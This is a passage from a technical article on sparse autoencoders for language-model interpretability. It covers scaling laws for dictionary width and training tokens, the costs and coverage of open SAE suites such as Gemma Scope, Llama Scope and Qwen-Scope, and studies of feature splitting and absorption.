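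However, AuxK may hinder latents for the rarest concepts. Latents are flagged as dead after 10 million tokens without firing, which is about 76 training steps at the GPT-4 team's usual batch size of 131,072 tokens. A latent that responds perfectly to a once-per-billion concept would therefore be flagged as dead for about 99% of training. During that time, AuxK can pull it towards unrelated errors on any token where it ranks among the 512 highest-scoring dead latents. Gao and colleagues note that one firing per 10 million tokens is "in some sense the minimum density", though the small $\alpha$ may let latents fire less often than that. They don't report how many rare latents AuxK disturbs.

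### Lowest error or full training

Gao and colleagues first divided compute between width and tokens much as Anthropic had, picking the combination with the lowest error even if the SAE was still improving. They measure error relative to always predicting the average activation, so an error of 0.3 corresponds to an EV of 70%. For GPT-4, the lowest error at each compute budget roughly followed

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\, C^{-0.084}$$

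where $C$ is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's. This gives an error of about 0.31 when $C$ is one ten-millionth and 0.24 when it is one hundred-thousandth. The exponent is small, so returns diminish quickly. Halving the part of the error that depends on compute would take about 3,800 times as much compute.

The team calls it "arguably unprincipled" to choose an SAE by its reconstruction error for a given amount of compute. People use a language model for its predictions, so it makes sense to pick the one that predicts best for a given amount of compute, even if more training would improve it further. Researchers use an SAE for its latents, and reconstruction is mainly a means of getting them. The SAE with the lowest error for its compute may contain many latents whose directions are still changing.

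Comparing errors across widths is also unfair, because a wider dictionary has more ways to describe each activation. If 32 latents are active, the choice of which 32 carries about 426 bits of information in a dictionary of 131,072 latents and about 650 bits in one of 16 million. The wider SAE can therefore reach a lower error even if its individual latents are no better.

The alternative is to train each SAE to convergence, when the error has almost stopped falling. This shows the best reconstruction the method can reach at a given width, regardless of how much compute it takes. Gao and colleagues suggest that, in practice, training would ideally stop somewhere between the two budgets.

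The team lacked the compute to train the 16-million-latent SAE past 40 billion tokens, and it had not converged by then. An SAE of that width would need more tokens to converge.

### How the data requirement grows with width

For SAEs that did converge, the number of tokens needed grew more slowly than the number of latents $n$:

$$T \propto n^{0.6} \ \text{(GPT-2 small)} \qquad T \propto n^{0.65} \ \text{(GPT-4)}$$

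The proportional-data argument from Claude 3 Sonnet, in which an SAE must see each concept a fixed number of times, has $T$ growing in step with $n$. The difference becomes large as dictionaries widen:

| Increase in latents | Increase in tokens at $n^{0.6}$ | At $n^{0.65}$ | If proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4 times | 4.5 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | 16 times | 20 times | 100 times |
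| 1,000 times | 63 times | 89 times | 1,000 times |

At the GPT-4 exponent, a dictionary with 100 times as many latents needs about 20 times as many tokens, and so about 2,000 times as much compute. If tokens had to grow in proportion to latents, it would need 10,000 times as much.

The exponents are approximate. The number of tokens to convergence depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and Gao and colleagues tried only a few rates. In one sweep over SAEs with 2,048 to 65,536 latents, convergence took 0.6 to 7.9 billion tokens, depending on the width and the learning rate. The team describes the individual fits as noisy, especially for GPT-4.

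By a rough calculation, the 16-million-latent SAE would have needed roughly 145 billion tokens to converge. This assumes that an SAE with 65,536 latents converges after 4 billion tokens, a figure chosen from within that range. The larger SAE is about 250 times as wide, so at the GPT-4 exponent it would need about 36 times as many tokens. On the same assumption, the 2.1-million-latent SAE that Wang and colleagues trained would converge after about 38 billion tokens, well below the 136 billion they used. Their SAE was trained on a different model at a different layer, so this second estimate is only a guide.

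Gao and colleagues say the trend must break at some point. Each token adjusts $k$ latents, so the average latent learns from $kT/n$ tokens over training. If $T$ grows as $n^{0.65}$, this number shrinks as $n^{-0.35}$ and would eventually be too small for a latent to learn a direction.

The average latent may not reach the break until the dictionary is much wider. With k = 32, one of the values the team tested, the average latent in a run of this size would learn from about 80,000 tokens. At the GPT-4 exponent, the dictionary would have to be about 720 times as wide for that number to fall to 8,000.

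The problem would come sooner for rare concepts. Under the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary 100 times as wide has latents for concepts 100 times rarer. If it trains on only 20 times as much text, its rarest concepts appear one-fifth as many times during training as the narrower dictionary's rarest concepts did.

The two estimates of data growth may both be right. Convergence here means that the average error has almost stopped falling, and rare latents contribute very little to that average, so an SAE could converge while its rarest latents were still changing. The $n^{0.65}$ law would then describe how much text is needed for good reconstruction, while the text needed for the rarest latents could still grow in proportion to width. Gao's team did not track rare latents separately, so its results can't show whether this is the case.

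### Width and sparsity together

The error also depends on how many latents may be active at once. Gao and colleagues fitted one formula for the error at convergence to GPT-4 SAEs with different values of $n$ and $k$:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26 \ln k \,-\, 0.017 \ln n \,-\, 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085 \ln k}$$

In words, the error is the sum of a part that shrinks as the dictionary widens and a part that does not. For a fixed $k$, the shrinking part falls as a power of $n$, with exponent $-0.017 - 0.042 \ln k$. The exponent becomes more negative as $k$ rises, so extra width helps more when more latents are active. Doubling the number of latents reduces this part of the error by about 11% at k = 32 and by about 14% at k = 128. These are the total errors that the formula gives:

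| | 16,384 latents | 131,072 latents | Unlimited width |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 32 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| k = 128 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

At 16,384 latents, raising the number of active latents (k) from 32 to 128 lowers the error about as much as making the dictionary eight times as wide. A low error can therefore come from allowing more active latents, without covering more concepts. The formula holds only for small k, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the number of dimensions in the activation.

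The last column is the irreducible term, which surprised the team. A language model has an irreducible error because text can't be predicted perfectly, but an SAE receives the activation it has to reconstruct, and with enough latents it could in principle reproduce any activation. Including the term still made the fits much better, possibly because part of each activation is noise with little structure for latents to capture. At k = 32, the formula caps EV at about 80%, however wide the dictionary becomes. This cap is extrapolated from a curve, so it may reflect slow improvement at large widths instead of a true limit.

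### Testing the latents

Gao and colleagues tested their latents on 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a review is positive, a text is in Greek, a person is a journalist, or a phrase is "blood pressure". For each task, they trained a simple classifier on each latent and kept the best one. The score is the classifier's average prediction loss, so lower is better. Giving each answer a 50% probability scores about 0.69, and using single dimensions of GPT-4's residual stream scores 0.600.

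On GPT-2 small, wider dictionaries generally scored better. Raising k improved scores only up to a point, after which they fell. Part of the gain from width could be luck, because the test keeps the best latent and a wider dictionary offers more candidates.

The gain during training is better evidence of learning because the width stays fixed. Scores for GPT-4 SAEs with about 128,000, 1 million and 16 million latents improved as training went on, even though the SAEs never saw the task labels. In the widest SAE, latents for these tasks began to develop only after about 10 billion tokens, a quarter of the run. The concepts are common, so the delay cannot come from a shortage of examples. The learning rate is one likely contributor. The highest rate at which training still converges falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, so the limit for 16 million latents is about 11 times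 lower than for 128,000.

These results don't show how many rare concepts GPT-4's SAE covers. French and high schools are far too common to test the limits of a 16-million-latent dictionary. The classifiers also use each latent's score before the top-k step, so a latent can do well on a task even if it never ranks high enough to fire.

A concept that occurs once per billion tokens would appear about 40 times in 40 billion independent tokens, so the training text probably contained examples of it even if the dictionary has no latent for it. More likely causes of a missing latent are the dictionary's limited width, the unfinished training, AuxK, or GPT-4 not using a separate feature for the concept. Without a frequency test like the one on Claude 3 Sonnet, there is no way to tell how often each of these is the cause.

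Many of the latents are also hard to interpret. Gao and colleagues found some that respond to technical ideas such as algebraic rings, and others that respond to the same concept in several languages. But when they looked at random activations instead of only the strongest, a large fraction did not fit a single meaning. They think better methods, more latents and more training tokens might fix this.

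### How much of GPT-4 the SAE preserves

The 16-million-latent SAE scores 98.2% on the loss-recovered scale when its reconstructions replace GPT-4's activations. Gao and colleagues consider this scale misleading because its baseline, zeroing the residual stream, damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. If GPT-4's normal loss were 2.0 and zeroing raised it to 12.0, an SAE that raised the normal loss to 2.18 would score 98.2%, even though an increase of 0.18 can be as large as the difference between successive generations of language models.

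The team therefore calculated how much training compute a language model would need to match the loss of GPT-4 with the SAE inserted. It would need 10% of GPT-4's training compute. By this measure, the reconstruction loses the information that GPT-4 gained from the other 90%.

The loss could come from missing concepts, from latents with slightly wrong directions, from the limit of k active latents, or from the irreducible part of the error, so the 10% figure doesn't mean that the SAE covers 10% of GPT-4's concepts. Like EV, this measure would hardly change if the SAE gained perfect latents for thousands of concepts that each appear once per billion tokens.

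### Wider dictionaries for larger models

Gao and colleagues repeated their measurements on a series of smaller models with the same design as GPT-4. With k fixed at 32, larger models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error. The error also fell more slowly with width in larger models, so they needed a greater increase in width for the same improvement. A dictionary that works well for a small open model may therefore be far too narrow for a commercial one. Larger models may need wider dictionaries because they have more features, or because their activations are harder to reconstruct for other reasons.

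OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), the summary published alongside the study, says that fully mapping the concepts in a frontier model may take billions or trillions of latents. If training tokens grow as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, a billion latents would need about 590 billion tokens and 900 times the compute of the 16-million-latent run. A trillion would need about 52 trillion tokens and 80 million times the compute. These estimates are probably too low, because they start from a run that had not converged and assume that the sublinear trend continues. If tokens must instead grow in proportion to the number of latents, a billion latents would need 2.5 trillion tokens.

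## Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope: what the open suites cost and cover

The largest dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 each describe a single layer. They can show that a concept is present at that layer, but not how earlier layers computed it or how later ones use it. To follow a computation through a model, researchers need SAEs at many layers. Few academic groups can afford to train them, so several larger teams have trained suites of SAEs on openly available language models and published the SAE weights.

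Google DeepMind released the first large suite, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), with SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B (about 2 and 9 billion parameters). Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. The team trained separate SAEs on each layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream.

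He, Shu and colleagues (2024) did much the same for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in *Llama Scope*. McDougall and colleagues followed with Gemma Scope 2. In 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team published *Qwen-Scope*, and a separate Alibaba group released a suite for chat models, which He, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*.

| Suite | Date | Subject models | Widths | Tokens per SAE | SAEs |
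|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | July 2024 | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, three layers of 27B | 16K to 1M | 4, 8 or 16 billion | over 400 |
| Llama Scope | October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 32K, 128K | not given | 256 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Gemma 3, five sizes from 270M to 27B | 16K to 1M | not given | about 1,200 |
| Qwen-Scope | May 2026 | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 32K to 128K | not given | 360 |
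| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | June 2026 | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, nine layers of 8B | 16K, 65K | 5, 7 or 9 billion | about 285 |

The last column counts one SAE for each combination of layer, site and width. The figures for the last three suites are calculated from their published configurations. Gemma Scope has over 2,000 SAEs and Qwen-Scope has 544 if versions with different sparsity are counted separately. Gemma Scope 2 also has a second version of each SAE for the chat models. Llama Scope's 256 include 64 transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input instead of rebuilding a single activation.

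### Many layers instead of one wide dictionary

Gemma Scope's SAEs have more than 30 million latents in total, nearly as many as Anthropic's widest dictionary. They probably cover far fewer concepts, because SAEs at different layers and sites can each have a latent for the same concept. Lieberum and colleagues say that many of the features likely overlap.

At most layers of Gemma 2 9B, the wider of the two SAEs has 131,072 latents. Under the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary of that size covers concepts as rare as about one per 131,000 tokens. Such a concept appears about 61,000 times in the 8 billion training tokens. A concept 100 times rarer still appears about 600 times, but under the rule it is unlikely to get a latent. If the rule carries over to Gemma, these SAEs miss rare concepts mainly because they have too few latents, and training on more text would add few of those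 concepts. Only six of the SAEs, at three residual-stream layers in each model, have 1 million latents.

The team trained wider SAEs on more text, but not in proportion to their width. SAEs with about 16,000 latents were trained on 4 billion tokens, those with 1 million on 16 billion, and all others on 8 billion. The widest SAEs therefore have 64 times as many latents as the narrowest but were trained on only four times as much text. Under the $n^{0.65}$ law from GPT-4, they would need about 15 times as many tokens to converge.

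If an SAE with 65,536 latents converges after 4 billion tokens, as assumed for GPT-4, the narrowest Gemma Scope SAEs would need about 1.6 billion tokens and the widest about 24 billion. By that estimate, the narrowest were trained on more than twice as many tokens as they needed, and the widest on only two-thirds as many as they needed. The figures for Gemma may be quite different, but differences between widths in this suite could partly reflect how close each SAE came to convergence.

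### Where the compute goes

A common estimate for training a neural network is six operations per parameter per token. Two are for running the network forward (a multiplication and an addition), and about four are for working out how to adjust it. An SAE with $M$ latents on activations of $n$ dimensions has about $2nM$ parameters, half in the encoder and half in the decoder, so training it on $T$ tokens takes about

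$$6 \cdot 2nM \cdot T = 12\,nMT$$

operations. Activations in the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B have 3,584 dimensions. An SAE with 1 million latents therefore has about 7.5 billion parameters, nearly as many as the model itself. Training it on 16 billion tokens takes about $7 \times 10^{20}$ operations.

Someone also has to run the language model to produce the activations. This needs only the forward step, at two operations per parameter per token, or about $3 \times 10^{20}$ operations for 9 billion parameters and 16 billion tokens. For a model with $P$ parameters, the two costs are equal when

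$$12\,nM = 2P, \quad \text{or} \quad M = \frac{P}{6n}$$

For Gemma 2 9B, this width is about 420,000 latents:

| Latents | SAE training compute, as a multiple of the model's forward pass |
|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.04 |
| 131,072 | 0.3 |
| 420,000 | 1 |
| 1,048,576 | 2.5 |
| 16 million | about 40 |

The comparison assumes that the forward pass supplies activations to only one SAE. In a suite, a single pass can supply activations for three sites in each of 42 layers, or 126 sites. If the compute for that pass is divided equally among the sites, each site's share equals the compute needed to train an SAE with about 3,300 latents. Even the narrowest Gemma Scope SAEs are wider than that, so most of the compute went into training SAEs.

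Adding up $12\,nMT$ for every SAE in Gemma Scope gives about $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ operations for one sparsity level. The team released about five levels per SAE on average, which brings the total to about $6 \times 10^{22}$. This is consistent with the team's figure of over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, which is usually estimated at $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), the announcement of the release, gives the total as about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. That comparison excludes the compute used to run the larger model whose predictions the 9B model was trained to imitate.

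If every width had the same number of sparsity levels, the 126 SAEs with 131,072 latents on the 9B model took about half the compute. The six with 1 million latents took about 30%. The 204 narrowest SAEs, which cover every site in both models, took about 4%.

The same $6 \times 10^{22}$ operations could have trained a single SAE on one of the 9B model's 42 layers, leaving the other 41 uncovered. At the GPT-4 run's ratio of 2,500 tokens per latent, that SAE would have had about 24 million latents and 59 billion training tokens. By the frequency rule, it could reach concepts about 180 times rarer than those at the threshold for an SAE with 131,072 latents, provided its latents stayed alive.

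OpenAI's method of skipping inactive latents would raise the break-even width to about 2.5 million latents if it achieved its theoretical sixfold saving. McDougall and colleagues adapted the method for Gemma Scope 2's multi-layer models, but did not find it worthwhile for their JumpReLU SAEs at the scale they trained.

Lieberum and colleagues report that training an SAE with 131,072 latents on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips takes 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 activations. At that speed, a run on 8 billion tokens takes about 24 hours. Most of the compute for a suite goes to repeating such runs for each layer, site and sparsity level.

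### Storing the activations

Lieberum and colleagues stored each number in an activation at 32-bit precision, which takes four bytes. One activation from Gemma 2 9B takes about 14 kilobytes, and 8 billion take about 100 tebibytes (a tebibyte is 1.1 terabytes). The team needed this much for each site at each layer, or about 17 pebibytes for both models. Extra tokens for the widest SAEs, the 27B model and a reserve brought the total to about 20 pebibytes, or 22 petabytes. Google DeepMind compares this to a million copies of English Wikipedia.

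The alternative is to run the language model again for each SAE. Doing so for every sparsity level of the main 9B SAEs would take about $7 \times 10^{22}$ operations, even if each run stopped at the layer it needed, which is more than it took to train all the SAEs in the suite. Lieberum and colleagues estimate that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. Storing activations also let them change the sparsity setting and retrain an SAE at any time. They note that generating activations during training makes more sense if disk space is limited or if a team knows all its settings in advance.

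Reading the data fast enough was another problem. An SAE needs so little computation per activation that training one on Gemma 2 9B at full speed requires reading more than 1 gibibyte per second from disk. The team built servers that read each batch once and pass it to several training jobs, which might use different sparsity settings, for example. Jobs that run at different speeds may miss some batches or receive them in a different order. Two Gemma Scope SAEs that are listed as differing only in sparsity may therefore have been trained on slightly different data.

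The team also shuffled less thoroughly than Anthropic had, mixing activations only within groups of about a million. They guessed that a perfect shuffle would not help much, but did not test this systematically.

He, Shu and colleagues used 16-bit numbers for Llama Scope, which halves the disk space each activation needs. They cite the Gemma Scope team's finding that 16-bit and 32-bit precision perform similarly. A team can also save space by storing fewer activations and training on them several times, a method Koriagin and colleagues tested. For Kimi K2 Thinking, a much larger open model, *interpretability infra at frontier scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports about 33 terabytes after compression for 3 billion tokens at a single layer. Goodfire describes this as enough for a first analysis.

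### Gemma Scope 2

Gemma Scope 2 covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has SAEs with about 16,000 and 262,000 latents at each of the three sites. At four layers per model, the suite adds SAEs of intermediate widths and residual-stream SAEs with 1 million latents. The widest SAEs are no wider than those in the first suite, but the standard wide SAE, with about 262,000 latents, has twice as many as the one for Gemma 2 9B.

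The training text came from the same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining text. For the chat versions of the models, McDougall and colleagues trained the finished SAEs further on conversations. They took user prompts from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and had the Gemma models write the replies. DeepMind researchers had earlier found that most latents carry over from a base model to its chat version, so training new SAEs from scratch would have wasted compute.

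They trained the SAEs with the Matryoshka method, which makes each SAE reconstruct an activation several times, first using only the latents at the start of its list and then using progressively more of the list. The first latents have to reconstruct the activation without the rest, which favours broad and common concepts. When the team checked a set of SAEs for the 1B model, latents near the start fired more often than later ones, though not in strict order.

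In the announcement of the suite, McDougall and colleagues say that Matryoshka training helps SAEs find more useful concepts and fixes certain flaws in the first Gemma Scope. They do not name the flaws there, but feature absorption and splitting are likely candidates. However, the technical paper lists whether Matryoshka SAEs resolve splitting as an open question.

The announcement also says that the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained "over 1 trillion total parameters". The trillion counts the weights of all the networks in the release and doesn't measure how much text they were trained on. About 130 SAEs with 1 million latents each, on activations the size of Gemma 2 9B's, would have that many parameters in total.

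Some of those parameters belong to models that span several layers. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones, so its parameter count grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. The team trained full cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, and initialized them from single-layer networks to save time.

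The paper gives no token counts, but it says that training largely followed the first suite, which suggests 4 to 16 billion training tokens per SAE. The storage figure allows a rough check. At 32-bit precision, one token's activations at three sites in every layer of all five models take about 7 megabytes, so 110 petabytes would hold activations for about 15 billion tokens. Data for the transcoders and the chat models would lower this estimate, and 16-bit storage would double it.

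### The Llama and Qwen suites

He, Shu and colleagues trained the Llama Scope SAEs on text sampled from SlimPajama, an open collection of web pages, code, books and scientific papers, and kept each source's original share. Because the collection is public, other researchers can estimate how often a concept occurred in the training distribution. They cannot do this for Gemma Scope or Qwen-Scope, because Google and Alibaba used private data. However, the main text of the Llama Scope paper gives no token count, so how many times a concept appeared in an SAE's training data remains unknown.

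The paper gives one example of a concept that only the wider dictionary contains. At a middle layer, the SAE with 128K latents has one that fires only on Brexit, while the closest latent in the 32K SAE responds to historical movements in general. The researchers checked a sample of latents by hand and found no pattern in about 10% of them.

They aimed for about 10% of latents not to fire during a 100,000-token test. This test is a hundredth of the usual length, so even a latent in the 128K SAE that fired once per 131,000 tokens on average would have about a 47% chance of looking inactive.

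An SAE saves other researchers money only if it works on text and models other than those it was trained on. The Llama Scope SAEs were trained on passages of up to 1,024 tokens. On documents of 8,192 tokens, the reconstruction error over the last 1,024 tokens was 12% higher than on the training data, and the average number of active latents rose from 50 to 55. The SAEs also worked on the chat version of Llama without retraining, except at the last layer. These results are averages, so they don't show whether the SAEs have latents for concepts that appear mainly in long documents or in chats.

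*Qwen-Scope* covers more models but only the residual stream. Most of its SAEs have 16 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions. Two of the models are mixtures of experts, which run only part of the network on each token. The team added SAEs with 64 times as many latents as dimensions for these two models to capture finer detail. The team used OpenAI's AuxK loss and reports that almost all of the SAEs ended with a negligible number of dead latents. The training section does not give the amount of text used.

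The Qwen3-Instruct suite is more clearly documented. He, Wang and colleagues trained its autoencoders on 5 billion tokens for the 1.7B model, 7 billion for the 4B and 9 billion for the 8B, all from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. They used 14 Nvidia H20 GPUs, so a fairly small group could train a similar suite. They chose chat models as closer to what people use, but educational web pages contain few conversations. Concepts that arise mainly when a model answers a user, such as refusing a request, may be rare in that text. Even so, the team found latents that, when strengthened, made the models refuse more often.

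On attention outputs, their SAEs with 65,000 latents preserved the model's performance less reliably than those with 16,000. The team suggests that the wider SAEs have more feature splitting or absorption. A shortage of text is not an obvious explanation. Both widths were trained on 5 billion tokens, which gave the wider SAEs about 76,000 tokens per latent, fewer than the narrower ones had but more than Gemma Scope's SAEs with 131,072 latents had.

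### The largest token budgets

None of the token counts published for the open suites comes close to OpenAI's largest. The GPT-4o run appears to have the highest published budget for any single SAE:

| Subject model | Latents | Tokens | Tokens per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.1 million | 136 billion | 65,000 |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 40 billion | 2,500 |
| Gemma 2 9B (Gemma Scope) | 1 million | 16 billion | 15,000 |
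| Qwen3-8B (Qwen3-Instruct SAE) | 65,536 | 9 billion | 137,000 |

One of the Claude 3 Sonnet runs, whose token counts remain unknown, may also belong near the top.

Smaller open releases use similar amounts of text or less. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compares the documentation of several SAEs for Pythia, a family of small research models. EleutherAI reports training some of its SAEs on 8.2 billion tokens and gives no figure for another set. A third release used about 2 billion, and the researchers trained one of their own SAEs for the comparison on only 101 million activations. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) used 1 billion tokens to train SAEs with 65,536 latents on Qwen3.5-9B, a ninth of what the Qwen3-Instruct team used for SAEs of the same width on a model of similar size.

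A trillion-token run would be far larger than any of these. Training an SAE with 1 million latents on Gemma 2 9B would take about $4.5 \times 10^{22}$ operations, or three-quarters of the compute for the whole first Gemma Scope. Storing all the activations for that one site would take about 14 petabytes. By the frequency rule, the SAE would still lack latents for most concepts that occur less than about once per million tokens.

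## Do wider dictionaries find new concepts or divide old ones?

The frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet suggests that rare concepts need wider dictionaries, but the extra latents in a wider dictionary can represent rare concepts or divide common ones more finely. Both lower the training loss, so what a larger SAE recovers depends on how training allocates the new latents.

### Splitting in the one-layer study

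Bricken and colleagues gave the first account of feature splitting in 2023. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on activations from the 512-neuron MLP of a one-layer transformer. To collect the activations, they ran the transformer on 40 million passages from the Pile, a public text collection, and kept 250 tokens from each. This gave 10 billion activations, and training used just over 8 billion of them, once each.

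The team writes that more training data made the latents "subjectively 'sharper' and more interpretable". This is an impression from reading latents, and sharpening the latent for a concept the dictionary already covers does not add a new concept. However, the team used a large dataset partly to recover rare concepts.

The clearest example of splitting concerns base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The SAE with 512 latents has one latent that fires on all base64 text. The SAE with 4,096 latents has three. One responds more to letters and another to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the strings and found that it responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text. With 16,384 latents there are many more. These latents all still respond to base64, but the third revealed a distinction that the researchers had not known to look for.

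Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited width would recover some ideal set of features, many of them in tight clusters of similar directions. On this view, a narrow dictionary covers roughly the same concepts with less specific latents. If this were the only effect of width, a narrow dictionary would lose detail but would not miss any concept entirely.

The study also found more features, and rarer ones, as the team added latents, which suggests that wider dictionaries reach new concepts too. But a latent can fire rarely without standing for a rare concept. In one dictionary, over a hundred latents respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. A latent for "the" in writing about machine learning fires rarely, although the word is common. Many other latents fired only about once in 10 million tokens, and almost none of those made sense to a reader.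 The team thinks these latents are a by-product of SAE training.

Templeton and colleagues found that wider dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet both divide old concepts and add new ones. Their 1M SAE has one latent for San Francisco, the 4M SAE has two, and the 34M SAE has eleven. The number of alive latents grew at about the same rate, so San Francisco latents remained nearly the same share of the alive latents. If every concept had split at that rate, no latents would have been left for new ones. But the 4M and 34M SAEs also have a group of latents for earthquakes, and the 1M SAE has nothing similar. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often wider dictionaries divide concepts or add new ones.

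### Moving latents between dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) counted new and divided concepts by moving latents from one SAE into another. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304 latents. Each SAE saw 300 million tokens, so differences between them cannot come from the total amount of text. The text per latent varied, from about 390,000 tokens in the narrowest SAE to about 3,000 in the widest.

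Leask and colleagues use a method they call stitching, which adds one latent from a wide SAE to a narrower one and measures the reconstruction error again. If the error falls because the narrow SAE lacked the latent's information, they call it a novel latent. A reconstruction latent duplicates information the narrow SAE already had, so the reconstruction now contains it twice. For example, if an activation has strength 3 along some direction and the narrow SAE reconstructs it correctly, adding a second latent that also fires at 3 along that direction brings the total to 6 and raises the squared error from 0 to 9.

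Trying every combination would take too much computation, so they sort latents by the cosine similarity between each one's decoder direction and the closest direction in the narrow SAE. A latent counts as novel if this similarity is below 0.7. They chose this cutoff because GPT-2 latents below it tend to lower the error and those above the cutoff tend to raise it, though there are exceptions on both sides.

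In the SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 latents (about 43%) were novel compared with the SAE with 768. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the narrower SAE has a similarity of only about 0.3. The narrower SAE reconstructs text worse where this latent is active, with an error of 3.29 compared with 2.70 elsewhere. In the wider SAE, this gap is half as large.

The other 879 latents resemble latents in the narrow SAE. If they cover the same concepts as its 768, then only 111 of the 768 extra latents divide those concepts more finely, and the other 657 represent something new. The split is more even when measured by error. Adding all 657 novel latents to the narrow SAE lowers its error by almost 10%, while the wider SAE's error is 18% lower. By this rough measure, about half of the improvement comes from new information. The stitched SAE has some advantage in this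 comparison, because adding latents without removing any also increases the number active on each token.

Some of the apparent novelty comes from chance differences between training runs. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same width, 94% of the latents had a counterpart above the cutoff, so about 6% looked novel without any increase in width, far below 43%.

In an earlier blog post, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, two members of the team, Bussmann and Leask, put the novel share lower, at 35%, and the similar share at 65%, but they do not state which pair of widths these figures describe. The 43% should not be read as a general rate either. A dictionary with 768 latents is so small that it lacks a latent for an everyday phrase, which leaves plenty for a wider one to add. Leask and colleagues did not test dictionaries with millions of latents, where the missing concepts are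 much rarer.

They repeated the experiment on two Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and again found both kinds. The change from helpful to harmful came at a similarity of about 0.4 for this pair, so the right cutoff depends on the model and the SAEs. The Gemma Scope team trained the wider SAE on twice as much text as the narrower one, so some of its novel latents may result more from the extra text than from the extra width.

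Llama Scope is more optimistic about splitting, concluding from the geometry of its latents that feature splitting itself allows an SAE to discover new features. The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. On Llama Scope's account, the wider Llama SAE's Brexit latent is a new feature, but under stitching it would be novel only if its direction were far enough from that of the narrower SAE's latent for historical movements.

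The looser standard is often more useful for rare concepts. An SAE that splits a latent for London into latents for its boroughs covers more concepts, even if the narrower SAE already reconstructed those activations fairly well. But splitting a latent for the word "the" into a hundred contexts does not improve coverage of boroughs or chemical elements.

### Latents that combine several concepts

Leask and colleagues also found that some latents in wide SAEs each resemble several latents of a narrower one. They explain this with the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes as six separate features. An SAE with six latents needs two to describe a blue square, one for "blue" and one for "square". An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination of colour and shape, so it needs only one at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the nine latents, although they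 contain no information that the six lack.

If objects have three attributes with ten possible values each, 30 latents can describe every object, but a dictionary with one latent per combination of values needs 1,000. An SAE could therefore become much wider without covering any more attributes.

To see how far real latents are combinations, the team trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE has 2,304 latents and uses about four of them to describe each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words that start with a capital E. As a check, the team gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the right latent out of five. It succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

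The parts also resemble latents that an ordinary SAE of similar width finds in GPT-2's activations, which suggests that many latents in the wide dictionary recombine what a narrow one already has. However, the decomposition explains only about 55% of the variance in the directions, and the remainder may include whatever is specific to Einstein. The wide SAE may be more useful even where it adds no information, since a researcher looking for Einstein can find one latent more easily than a pattern of six.

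Wider dictionaries also did not reliably make known concepts easier to detect. When the team used the single best latent to predict attributes such as a review's sentiment or a text's language, accuracy rose with width on some datasets but not on others.

### Absorption

Specific latents can also stop a general one from firing where it should, as with the "mammal" latent that no longer fires on pigs. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They studied it using the first letters of words, because the right answer is always known and a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on a language model's activations) can recover it.

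One Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 latents, has a latent that appears to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its firings that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases on which it fires), is 0.81. A latent that never fired wrongly would reach that score by firing on about 68% of S words. In a sample prompt, this latent fires on most S words but not on "short", even though the model can spell that word.

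A latent that responds to variants of the word "short" fires there instead. Its direction contains a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it supplies a similar amount of the S direction. To check that the model relies on this, Chanin and colleagues switched the "short" latent off and measured how strongly the model still favoured the correct letter. The effect was far larger than for any other latent. When they removed the S component from the latent beforehand, switching it off had no significant effect.

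The loss function rewards this arrangement. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are two features at right angles, each of strength 1 when present. Let $p_{11}$ be the probability that both are present and $p_{10}$ the probability of an S word other than "short". Let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). Chanin and colleagues prove that the reconstruction can be perfect at every value of $\delta$, while the average latent activity is

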